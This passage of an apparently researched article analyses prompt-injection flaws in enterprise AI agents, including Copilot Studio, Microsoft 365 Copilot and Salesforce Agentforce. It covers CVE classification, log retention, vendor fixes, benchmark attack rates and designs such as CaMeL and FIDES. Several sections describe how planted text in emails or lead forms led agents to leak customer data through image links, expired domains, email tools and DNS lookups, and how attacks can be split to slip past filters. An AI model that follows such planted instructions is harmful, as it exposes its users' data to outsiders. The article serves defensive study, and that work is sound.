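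CWE-1427 has existed since November 2024, so Microsoft could have used it for all three Copilot flaws. Instead, it appears to have moved EchoLeak from CWE-77 to CWE-74. The current record doesn't include the earlier class or a reason for the change. Moving to a broader class makes some sense if Microsoft thought CWE-77 was wrong because a prompt isn't a command in the usual sense, but it also makes the record harder to find. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes that class's level of detail as the preferred one for identifying root causes, whereas Microsoft moved EchoLeak to a less specific class.

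ShareLeak fits CWE-1427 well if Capsule is right that Copilot Studio joined the form comment directly to the agent's system instructions. Such a prompt would give the model little chance of telling the two apart.

Classifying EchoLeak is harder. MITRE warns that a different class may be needed when a product builds prompts from "third-party sources that should not have been trusted", and gives indirect prompt injection as an example, but it doesn't name the alternative. The advice also fits Copilot poorly, because Copilot is meant to read email from outsiders. It should not have let that email influence the use of other data.

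One possibility is CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data with trusted data. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns CVEs, listed both CWE-349 and CWE-1427 for a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix. Listing both for EchoLeak would have described the mix of outside email and internal files and still made the record easy to find. A CVE record can have several classes, and one on CIRCL's list has four.

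MITRE's example shows why "neutralisation" suits some prompt injections better than others. A program asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers, and an attacker adds a request for a poem after the second number. The developer can prevent this by accepting only "CWE" followed by a hyphen and digits. Comments have no fixed format, so a similar check could have stopped ShareLeak only by rejecting ordinary comments too.

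### Why 29 records is an undercount

In mid-November 2026, CIRCL's index had 29 records under CWE-1427. The count is rising quickly and varies by index. GCVE's *CWE-1427* had 19 when its newest record was from 13 October, but vuln.today's *CWE-1427* had only 17 when its newest record was from 6 November.

The 29 records can't include EchoLeak, ShareLeak or SearchLeak, three of the best-documented prompt injections in workplace software, because Microsoft gave them other classes. Microsoft's Copilot records may include other prompt injections, but descriptions like the one for the Word flaw make them impossible to count.

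Some of the 29 don't belong in a count of indirect injections. In one, a logged-in user asks a chat assistant to reveal its system prompt, which is direct injection. In another, an attacker with high privileges can make an installer for Johnson Controls building-control software load the wrong file. The description mentions a language model only in the name of the weakness class, and Johnson Controls probably chose that class by mistake.

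The differences also distort comparisons between vendors. Another index page titled *CWE-1427* lists four records for Salesforce developer tools. A buyer who searched by that class would find Salesforce's flaws but none of Microsoft's three, even though Microsoft published CVEs for all of them.

### How many CVEs involve AI?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, avoided relying on vendors' classes. The study used a group of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025, with some agents proposing a category and others criticising the choice. The categories were:

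- **Non-AI:** about 98.4% of the records.
- **AI supply chain:** about 1.05%, or roughly 1,340 records. These were traditional vulnerabilities in the software used to build and run AI.
- **Adversarial AI:** about 0.52%, or roughly 670 records. These involved attacks on AI itself, which the agents then sorted using a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency.

Traditional flaws therefore outnumbered attacks on AI by about two to one. Disclosures of these attacks began to increase in 2024. The figure of 670 covers more than prompt injection, because adversarial AI also includes other attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data.

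With so few positive cases, small classification errors could change the result considerably. If the agents wrongly put 0.5% of the other records in the adversarial category, they would produce about 640 false cases. Missed cases are also likely, because a model that reads only ShareLeak's description has no evidence that the flaw involved a prompt. Maugeri recommends making CVE records more detailed and adding full advisories and weakness classes to the analysis.

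Other counts use broader definitions or different samples. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a Trend Micro report that found more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, or 4.42% of the year's total. That is more than Maugeri found in almost five years, so the two counts must use different definitions of "AI-related".

Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* examined more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors and found what it calls evidence of exploitation for 4.2%. That figure combines attacks seen in the wild with other signs of risk, so the share with confirmed attacks may be smaller. But it may also miss attacks on hosted agents, since these may leave traces only on the vendor's servers, where outside researchers can't see them.

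Incident lists are a poor way to estimate how many flaws lack a CVE. OWASP publishes regular round-ups of AI incidents, including one for 1 January to 11 April 2026, but it selects the cases and doesn't claim to cover everything. If one of eight incidents in such a list has a CVE, that doesn't mean vendors refused to assign CVEs for the other seven.

Some incidents could never receive a CVE. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* describes an OWASP report that includes a breach of Mexican government agencies, in which attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help find and exploit weaknesses. That use doesn't imply a flaw in either product. A fair estimate of how often product flaws get CVEs would start with confirmed flaws and check how many had one.

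Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, even though few incidents have been recorded. The ranking is evidence of practitioners' concerns, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

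### Save the logs first

When a CVE appears for an agent platform, customers should save their logs immediately, even if the record contains almost no detail, because the useful logs may expire before the details are published.

A company that kept its Copilot Studio logs for 90 days would still have had logs from as far back as 24 October, a month before Capsule found the flaw, when Microsoft published ShareLeak's record on 22 January 2026. By the time Capsule published the details on 15 April, its logs would have gone back only to 15 January, the day of the fix, so if the company had waited for those details, it would have lost its records of the whole exposure period.

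CISA's assessment of "no known exploitation" isn't a good reason to skip this step. CISA made it on 24 January, when customers didn't yet know what an attack would look like and so could hardly have reported one.

### Which evidence does the vendor hold?

Once the details are public, the customer can look for evidence of the planted text, the agent's actions and the data leaving. How much it can find without the vendor's help depends on the attack.

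| Evidence | What the customer can check | What only the vendor can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Form entries, received emails and shared documents | Deleted content, if the vendor keeps it |
| The agent's actions | Changes in connected databases that the customer runs | Prompts, retrieved passages and tool calls |
| Data sent by email | Sent mail and mail-server logs | Usually nothing more |
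| Data sent through an image or link | The browser's first request, if the company logs web traffic | Later requests from the vendor's own servers |

ShareLeak is relatively easy to investigate because the attacker's comment was a form entry and the data left by email. It's better to search for a result that should never happen, because that works however the attacker worded the comment. For the warranty agent from earlier, the company could look for any email that contains more than one customer's order, or an order that doesn't belong to the recipient. Searching comments for words such as "ignore" or "instructions" would miss an attack phrased as an ordinary request.

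EchoLeak is much harder for a customer to check, because the customer's own logs would show only a normal-looking request to Teams. The customer might find the attacker's email in a mailbox, but would need Microsoft's logs to learn whether Copilot had retrieved the email and what data had left. Outsiders therefore had no practical way to verify Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak had affected no customers.

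eSecurity Planet recommends monitoring Copilot's activity, its searches and its use of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. That is sensible, but it works only if Microsoft records enough detail and lets the customer see it. A log entry that an employee used Copilot at 10:15 is of little use without the passages it retrieved. Customers should find out what the logs contain before an incident, and regularly export a copy if the vendor deletes them quickly.

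If the logs are incomplete, a lack of suspicious entries isn't evidence that nothing leaked, so the company has to base its response on what the agent could reach. Replacing an API key is little trouble compared with the harm a stolen one could do, so it makes sense to replace every key the agent could reach. If the agent could also reach customers' addresses, which can't be replaced, the company may need legal advice on whether to notify those customers.

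### Find similar agents and limit them

Microsoft's fix for ShareLeak protected existing agents from that attack, but an agent with the same trigger and tools may be exposed to the next one. A customer should therefore list its agents and record:

- what starts each agent, and whether outsiders can supply the text it reads
- whose permissions it uses and which data it can reach
- whether it can send email, open web addresses or change records
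- which actions need a person's approval.

Agents that run in the background need particular attention. OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, received a CVE in November 2026 because, according to vuln.today, its approval check treated actions outside a chat as already authorised. A malicious message in a connected Gmail or Slack account could make the assistant forward email without showing the user anything. By default, the assistant checked for new content every 20 minutes. An administrator who tested the approval check only in a chat could have concluded that it worked.

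Making this list doesn't require attack logs, but a large company will probably need the platform's own list of agents and connections, because asking each department may miss agents whose builders have left. If the vendor offers no complete list, the customer can search its mail and file systems for accounts and permissions that agents use.

The company can then remove access that its agent doesn't need, such as the ability to email outsiders or look up other customers' orders. These limits don't depend on the vendor's logs, and they help even if the company never learns whether someone attacked it.

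The main control for an enterprise copilot is each employee's access permissions. eSecurity Planet recommends reviewing these permissions in SharePoint, OneDrive, Exchange and Teams, and using sensitivity labels. These steps reduce how much a successful attack can expose, but Copilot can still reach whatever the employee needs for work.

### What to ask the vendor

A customer can quote the CVE identifier when asking the vendor for the information missing from the record. The most useful questions are:

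1. When did the vulnerable behaviour begin, and when did the fix reach our account?
2. Which step of the attack did you block?
3. Does the fix cover agents we built before that date, or do we need to change or republish them?
4. Did you search your logs for attacks on our account, and how far back do those logs go?
5. Can you give us the records of what our agents read and sent during that period?

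The fourth question matters most when data could have left through the vendor's servers. A vendor's statement that it has "no evidence of exploitation" is reassuring if it kept detailed logs for the whole period and searched them for this attack, but means very little if it kept logs for only two weeks.

The answers to the second and third questions help a customer decide whether to reconnect a tool or keep it disabled. A vendor may withhold details that would help attackers, but it can usually name the step without publishing the prompt or the filter's rules. Large customers can ask for this information and a minimum log-retention period in their contracts. Smaller customers often have only the CVE record, the researchers' article and the logs the vendor chooses to show them.

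## What does a vendor change when it fixes one?

A vendor usually fixes a prompt-injection flaw by changing a control outside the language model, such as a filter, a list of permitted sites or an approval step. The model may still follow planted instructions as readily as before. How much the fix protects customers depends on what the vendor changed, and vendors often don't disclose that.

| What the vendor changes | What an outsider can check | What an attacker can still vary |
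|---|---|---|
| Blocks known attack text | Whether the reported prompt still works | Wording, language and topic |
| Closes an exfiltration channel | Whether test data still leaves by that route | The route |
| Reduces the agent's access | Whether the agent can still fetch a forbidden record | What the agent does with the data it can still reach |
| Requires human approval | Whether the action waits, and what the approver sees | How harmless the request looks, and routes that need no approval |
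| Changes the model or its standing instructions | How often a set of attacks succeeds | Wording and the number of attempts |

An outsider can test a closed channel, a permission or an approval step by telling the agent to do the forbidden thing, because the rule should hold no matter who asks. If the agent doesn't do it, the tester still has to check that the software blocked the action, because a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

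### Blocking the attacker's text

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a fix that seems to have acted mainly on the attacker's text. Microsoft's official YouTube channel had featured a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built in Copilot Studio. Zenity's researchers built and attacked a smaller replica.

The agent ran whenever an email reached its inbox, whoever had sent it. Its job was to fill in missing details about the customer and forward the request to the right employee. It had a file listing who handled each account and a tool for looking up records in Salesforce, which held the replica's customer data.

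The attack did not require anyone to open an email or click anything. The researchers first got the agent to email them the names of its files and tools. They then sent an email that named the account file and told the agent to reply with its contents, which it did. The replica's file had only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs says the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time. Another email explained how to use the Salesforce tool, and the agent sent back dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted into one message.

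Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft acknowledged it a week later, reproduced the behaviour by 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, 62 days after the report. Zenity tested the fix the next day and recorded "a successful remediation". On 28 April Microsoft paid $8,000 and rated the flaw critical, with information disclosure as its impact.

Yet the same article warns that "prompt injection is still possible" in Copilot Studio. Both can be true because the test showed only that Zenity's own emails no longer worked. Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity inferred from its tests that the fix was mainly a prompt-injection classifier, but did not publish enough detail for others to check this.

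Zenity also published no new email that got past the fix. It argued that attackers can always find another phrasing, tone or language, and compared the fix to adding one sample of malware to a deny list. That comparison slightly understates what a trained classifier can do, because it may recognise rewordings that weren't in its training data, while a deny list stops only the text it contains. Zenity sells security for agents, so it had a commercial reason to say that Microsoft's protection wasn't enough.

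But later events support Zenity's warning. Seven months after Microsoft's April fix, Capsule Security found ShareLeak, in which planted text again made a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to a stranger. The fix had evidently not stopped such leaks in general. ShareLeak is weaker evidence about the classifier itself, because the text arrived through a SharePoint form and Microsoft may have filtered forms differently from emails.

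An attacker may also be able to avoid a filter by spreading the instructions over several harmless-looking messages. A filter that judges each message separately could pass them all. Capsule described attacks of this kind, according to VentureBeat.

Zenity advised specifying exactly which email addresses can trigger an agent. That would work well for an agent that handles mail from a few suppliers, but a customer-service agent has to accept email from people the company has never heard from.

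### Did Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak fail?

Some websites say that ShareLeak still worked after Microsoft patched it. Claw Times, for example, calls it a "critical finding" that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. If that were true, companies would have had good reason to switch off their form-reading agents in April 2026.

The claim seems to come from a misreading of VentureBeat's headline, *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. The headline mentions the patch before the leak, but according to the article, the leak happened during Capsule's own testing. "Anyway" refers to the data leaving in that test even though one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the request.

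Other accounts of Capsule's findings don't mention a failed patch either. CSO Online, which saw Capsule's disclosures before publication, writes that Microsoft patched the flaw after learning of it. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) calls the flaw "patched and assigned CVE-2026-21520". Capsule was launching a product that day to block unsafe agent actions, so it would have had a strong commercial reason to publicize a failed Microsoft patch.

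Claw Times doesn't say who repeated the attack or when. It also calls the patch four months old, but Microsoft had deployed it exactly three months earlier. Most likely, Capsule ran its tests before the patch and Claw Times reversed the order of the two events.

None of these accounts says that Capsule retested the attack after January, so they don't show that the patch worked either. Zenity did check its own emails against Microsoft's fix. Microsoft says it fixed ShareLeak, but there is no public description of what it changed. It may have separated form text from the system instructions, which would block this entry point fairly thoroughly, or it may only have set a filter to recognise fake system messages.

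### Closing one exit at a time

Closing an exfiltration channel is easier to verify than blocking text, but it can take more than one attempt. Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in April 2025. Adir Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that in May Microsoft found more security issues around the flaw. Aim held back its research until Microsoft had finished fixing them.

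A safeguard can also apply the right rule too late. Copilot's search page was supposed to turn the model's output into plain text so that the browser wouldn't load images. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that the page did this only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it sent the image request before the output was converted. A tester who looked only at the finished answer would have thought the safeguard worked.

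Closing one exit may protect customers very little if others stay open. The three exits in ReLeak, a later set of attacks on Copilot, worked independently. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft closed the exit through Copilot's code sandbox on 17 September 2026, the one through generated documents on 11 November and the one through Bing on 15 November. For almost eight weeks after the first fix, an attacker who knew all three could have sent the same kind of email and used either of the other two.

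Blocking one way of getting data out of a product doesn't block it in other products. Zenity traces the use of images to carry data out of AI assistants back to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing assistant. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both used it two years later.

### Agentforce: three leaks from a sales form

Attacks on Salesforce's Agentforce show what can happen after a vendor blocks one route by which data can leave. Three research teams each planted instructions in the same kind of public form, which adds potential customers, known as leads, to a company's CRM, its database of customers and sales.

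Noma Security reported **ForcedLeak**, the first of these cases, on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that the form's description field accepted up to 42,000 characters, ample room for injected instructions.

Noma first asked the agent which colour results from mixing red and yellow. Dataconomy (2025) reports that it answered "Orange", which showed that it would respond to requests unrelated to sales. Restricting it to sales topics would not have prevented the theft, because the planted text also asked for leads' email addresses, a normal request for a sales agent.

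The agent then put those addresses into an image link. Salesforce's interface loaded images only from approved domains, but one of the domains had expired. Noma registered it and received the data in its server logs. The Hacker News (2025) gave the flaw's CVSS score as 9.4.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and corrected its list. It also introduced Trusted URLs, a control that checks the web addresses in an agent's answers. According to PromptArmor, when an answer appears in Salesforce's web app, the software replaces any address that isn't on the trusted list with a redaction notice. An outsider can easily test this by asking the agent to write a link to an unlisted site. Salesforce also advised customers on configuring the list. The protection depends partly on their choices, because an attacker who gained control of a site they had added could use it to receive stolen data.

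PipeLeak, which Capsule published on 15 April 2026, sent data out through the agent's email tool, so it did not need a web address. When an employee asked the agent to review a planted lead, the agent looked up other leads and emailed them out, and the employee saw no sign of it. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that his team found no limit on how many records the agent would send.

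Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the email route "configuration-specific" and pointed out that customers could require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that the defaults were insecure and that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

Salesforce then appears to have moved towards Capsule's position. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, quotes a Salesforce spokesperson as saying that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required confirmation by default for agents' email actions. This report should be treated with some caution because Claw Times made an error about ShareLeak. If the report is accurate, Salesforce accepted that customers should not have to find and turn on this protection themselves, even though it had called the problem a configuration issue.

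**SalesBleed** sent data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which a browser uses to look up a server's numerical address before contacting it. If the server's name is "acme-50000.attacker.example", whoever runs attacker.example can learn from the lookup that Acme has a deal worth 50,000, even if the browser never loads a page. A full name can hold only about 250 characters, so stealing a lot of data takes many lookups, but company names and deal sizes fit easily.

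In *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Poireault (2026) reports that Zenity used this method to get data past the Trusted URLs control. The instructions again arrived through Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form. Zenity reported the attack in June 2026, Salesforce finished fixing its URL redaction on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September.

The attack could also do harm inside the company. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) describes how planted text could make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Employees might well trust a link from their own company's agent, and the attacker would not need to extract any data through Agentforce.

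| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Researchers | Noma | Capsule | Zenity |
| Exit | Image request to an expired domain | The agent's email tool | DNS lookup |
| Fix | Corrected domain list and Trusted URLs | "Specific scenario" fixed and email approval on by default, according to Claw Times | Gap in URL redaction closed |

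### What the three leaks say about Salesforce's fixes

Text in a lead form could still redirect an Agentforce agent almost a year after Noma first reported the problem. This is good evidence that Salesforce's early fixes addressed the consequences of an injection without preventing it. Zenity drew a similar conclusion and extended it to any agent with what amounts to the lethal trifecta.

SalesBleed exposed a failure in Trusted URLs, Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak, by getting data out through a route that the control should have covered. Salesforce could repair that gap like any other software defect. PipeLeak does not show that the control failed, because it used email and Salesforce designed Trusted URLs for web addresses. Salesforce could not remove email to block this route without making many agents useless.

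The fixes had some effect, since Noma's image link no longer works and Capsule and Zenity each had to find another way to get data out. Nobody has published how many attempts they needed, so we can't tell from these three cases whether attacking Agentforce became harder. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that succeed, so even dozens of failed attempts on Agentforce between April and June 2026 would have left no public trace.

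The cases also provide little evidence about Salesforce's injection filter. Salesforce describes a model that estimates the probability that each user prompt is an attack, so that the software can intervene before the prompt reaches an agent. In all three attacks, the hostile text was in a lead record, and the employee's request, if there was one, was harmless. The filter may have examined only the request, in which case the attacks didn't test it, or it may have also examined the record and failed to detect them.

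Three disclosures in a year don't show that Agentforce is less safe than its competitors. Researchers had a reason to return to it, because they could use each published attack as a starting point. An agent builder with no disclosures may have attracted less attention from researchers.

### When a person has to approve

Human approval could have stopped PipeLeak if the person had read the email before approving it. Customers can check that their agent requires approval by asking it to send a test message and seeing whether it waits.

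The approver also needs to see enough to recognise an attack. Suppose the warranty agent from earlier prepares a reply that contains fifty other customers' orders. If the approval screen shows only the recipient and the subject line, the email looks like an ordinary answer about a broken dishwasher. An attacker can exploit this by asking the agent to put the stolen orders below a plausible reply.

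The other difficulty is workload. At 200 claims a day and 20 seconds per email, a reviewer would spend more than an hour a day approving messages, nearly all of them harmless. After a few weeks, the reviewer may well approve them without reading them.

Paz is right that "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent", as he told VentureBeat, but a company can require approval for only some operations. Salesforce's default reportedly applies to email actions, and the appliance company could narrow it further by requiring approval only when an email goes to an address that isn't on file or contains an order that doesn't belong to the recipient. Ordinary software can check both conditions exactly, however the attacker phrased the instructions, and most replies would go out without delay.

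Even well-designed approval covers only the operations that the platform treats as actions. In SalesBleed, the data left through a DNS lookup, which no employee would have been asked to approve. Requiring approval for emails would not have blocked that route.

Capsule's alternative is a product that uses small language models to judge each tool call before it runs. This avoids the delay but brings back the classifier's problem, because those models also have to estimate whether a request is hostile. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that analysing intent "cannot always work" and that it is better to monitor what agents do. CrowdStrike sells that kind of monitoring, so both companies have a commercial interest in the approach they favour.

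### Taking away data and tools

Reducing an agent's access is the most dependable protection a vendor can add without changing the model. It is also easy to verify because the test doesn't involve the model. If the warranty agent is supposed to see only the claimant's own order, the company can log in with the agent's account and try to open another customer's order.

The reported fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed restricted web addresses but not the records an agent could read. Zenity noted that it had used planted text to request company names and deal sizes, but could have requested anything the agent's record-lookup tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts.

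Vendors have an understandable reason to leave such access alone. Customers chose those connections, and a server-side change that suddenly removed them would break agents that businesses depend on. Tightening the defaults for new agents is easier, but older agents then keep their broad access until their owners review them.

A cap on the number of records per run would be less disruptive. It would have limited PipeLeak, where Capsule never hit a maximum. With a limit of one order per run, an attacker would have to submit at least 500 claims to get 500 orders from the warranty agent, and staff would have a fair chance of noticing. The cap would not stop an attacker from requesting one important customer's order by name.

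Restrictions also have to apply to the data itself. Capsule told VentureBeat that a coding agent, on a platform it did not name, had a rule limiting which files it could open but found another path to the same data. Outsiders cannot check this account without the product's name, but it resembles the GitHub case in which a filter removed secret keys from one process but left them readable in others. Removing the agent account's permission to read the data would block every path that uses that account.

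### Changing the model

A vendor can also retrain the model, replace it or give it new standing instructions, as Google did after text in a GitHub issue made its coding agent publish a key. This change could prevent more kinds of harm than any other in the table. A model that ignored planted text would be safe against exits nobody has found yet. It would also avoid harms that need no exit, such as giving an employee the wrong bank account number for a supplier.

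Training the model to ignore injected instructions is also the hardest change for outsiders to verify, for the same reasons that make a classifier hard to retest. The fix may not last, because the vendor's next model may be better at writing code but worse at ignoring instructions in an email. Testers therefore have to recheck the model's behaviour after every update, whereas a link filter that nobody has edited will probably still pass a test it passed three months earlier.

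## Can better models or safer designs remove the flaw itself?

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than 2025 models did, but no developer has shown that a model always will. Safer designs use ordinary software to limit what happens if the model follows the attacker's text. This can rule out data theft for some agents, but those agents can no longer do some of their work.

### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent

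The standard remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's input, and the database parses the command. It then treats the input only as a value, so nothing the visitor types can change the command.

A database that fixes its instructions before it reads the data doesn't have to detect hostile input. A language model has no equivalent step, so training can make it more likely to ignore planted text but can't guarantee that it will.

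SQL injection also took a long time to decline, even though a complete remedy existed. David C writes that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and such attacks are now rare. He doubts that prompt injection will ever have a comparable remedy, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

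### What developers expect

Two weeks after that essay, OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection with scams and social engineering. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but the company was still optimistic about reducing the harm. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, OpenAI planned to find new attacks automatically, train its models against them and add safeguards around the model.

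Some later commentary was more hopeful. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios. Microsoft's researchers had been more cautious the month before. Their *Information-flow control* advises developers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do. This can be sound planning advice even if attacks become very rare.

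### How often attacks succeed

The best public figures come from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card's comparison, which uses a benchmark of indirect attacks from the security company Gray Swan. TechFeed, summarising another site's article, describes 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The table adds figures for two other Claude tests and for OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

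| Model | Indirect attack on | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan scenarios | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan scenarios | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan scenarios | 15 | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan scenarios | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan scenarios | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's agent tests | Average per attack | 3.77% |
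| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |

VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 resisted every attack as a coding agent, but that attacks usually succeeded in the end when it operated a graphical interface. Added safeguards lowered the success rate of those attacks only from 78.6% to 57.1%. A customer therefore can't apply the figure for one kind of agent to another.

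Different tests can also rank the same models differently. Sol was the most robust version of GPT-5.6 on the Gray Swan benchmark but the least robust of the three in OpenAI's indirect tests, although the gap was small. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the figures were 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, and none of these percentages is the probability of a breach in a real product. In the same tests, only about 0.05% of automated direct attacks on Sol succeeded, which is why indirect attacks should have separate figures.

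Anthropic's lead also warrants some caution. According to TechFeed, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes to develop the benchmark on which its own models came first. The perfect browser score also leaves some uncertainty. If an attack fails in 129 comparable scenarios, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

### A hundred emails

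An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each email independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per email, 100 emails give the attacker a 63% chance. If a better model cuts the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to 9.5%, but the attacker can get it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails. A tenfold reduction is a large improvement in a model, but the attacker may be able to offset it with very little extra effort.

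Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the formula.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (2025) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
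| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (2025) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan (2026) | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (2026) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The most likely reason for the lower measured figures is that some targets are much easier than others. If one of 100 agents always obeys planted text and the other 99 never do, the average success rate for a single attempt is 1%, and the share of agents compromised after 100 attempts on each is still 1%. If every agent instead had a 1% chance of obeying each time, about 63 of them would probably obey at least once in 100 attempts. For a given average single-attempt rate, any mix of easy and hard targets lowers the success rate over repeated attempts.

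The formula can also give too low a result, because attackers can learn from a partial success and rewrite the email to build on it. Many of these products are on sale to anyone, so an attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked. The success rate of a single attempt is then a poor measure of the danger from that one email. David C suggests that companies watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, but practice runs in the attacker's own account leave nothing in the victim's logs.

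### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences worked by emphasising the trusted text or the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, but a search program that could revise its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

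Those results are for the defences of 2025, and newer models do much better, even against attackers that adapt. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attack program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The program succeeded in 8.0% of its attacks on the model alone and 1.4% after Anthropic added its improved safeguards. These are percentages of individual attacks, so the chance of at least one success in a given environment could be higher.

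The method of Nasr and colleagues is still a good reason to interpret Opus 5's 2.0% score carefully. If TechFeed's description is right, the benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks chosen because they work in many situations. A low score is good evidence of resistance to attacks that already circulate, but weaker evidence of resistance to someone who spends three weeks writing an email for one particular product.

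### Keeping the email away from the planner

The alternative is to design the agent so that a successful injection can do little damage. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in restricted Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a policy.

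*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's version, a research system called FIDES. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a complete program. Suppose an employee asks a FIDES agent to summarise three recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the top message in her mailbox to an outside address.

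1. The planning model has seen only the employee's request. It calls the tool that reads email.
2. The software labels the text of the emails as untrusted and stores it under a name such as "#read_emails_0". The planning model sees the name but not the text.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise whatever is stored under that name. The quarantined model reads the attacker's order and may well obey it, but it can only produce text. The software stores that text under a second name and labels it untrusted as well.
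4. The planning model calls the tool that sends messages. It gives the manager as the recipient and the second name as the content.
5. The software checks the call before running it. The choice of tool and recipient came from the employee's request, so the policy can allow the message even though its content is untrusted.

The model that chose the recipient has seen only the names, whereas in an ordinary agent it would already have read the attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but the attacker can't choose where it goes.

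Some requests can't be planned without information from the email. If the employee wants a calendar event whenever someone asks for a meeting, the plan depends on whether the email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no" and show only that answer to the planning model. An attacker can still trigger the calendar step by faking a request, but can't pass a new instruction through a yes-or-no answer.

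### Labels for readers

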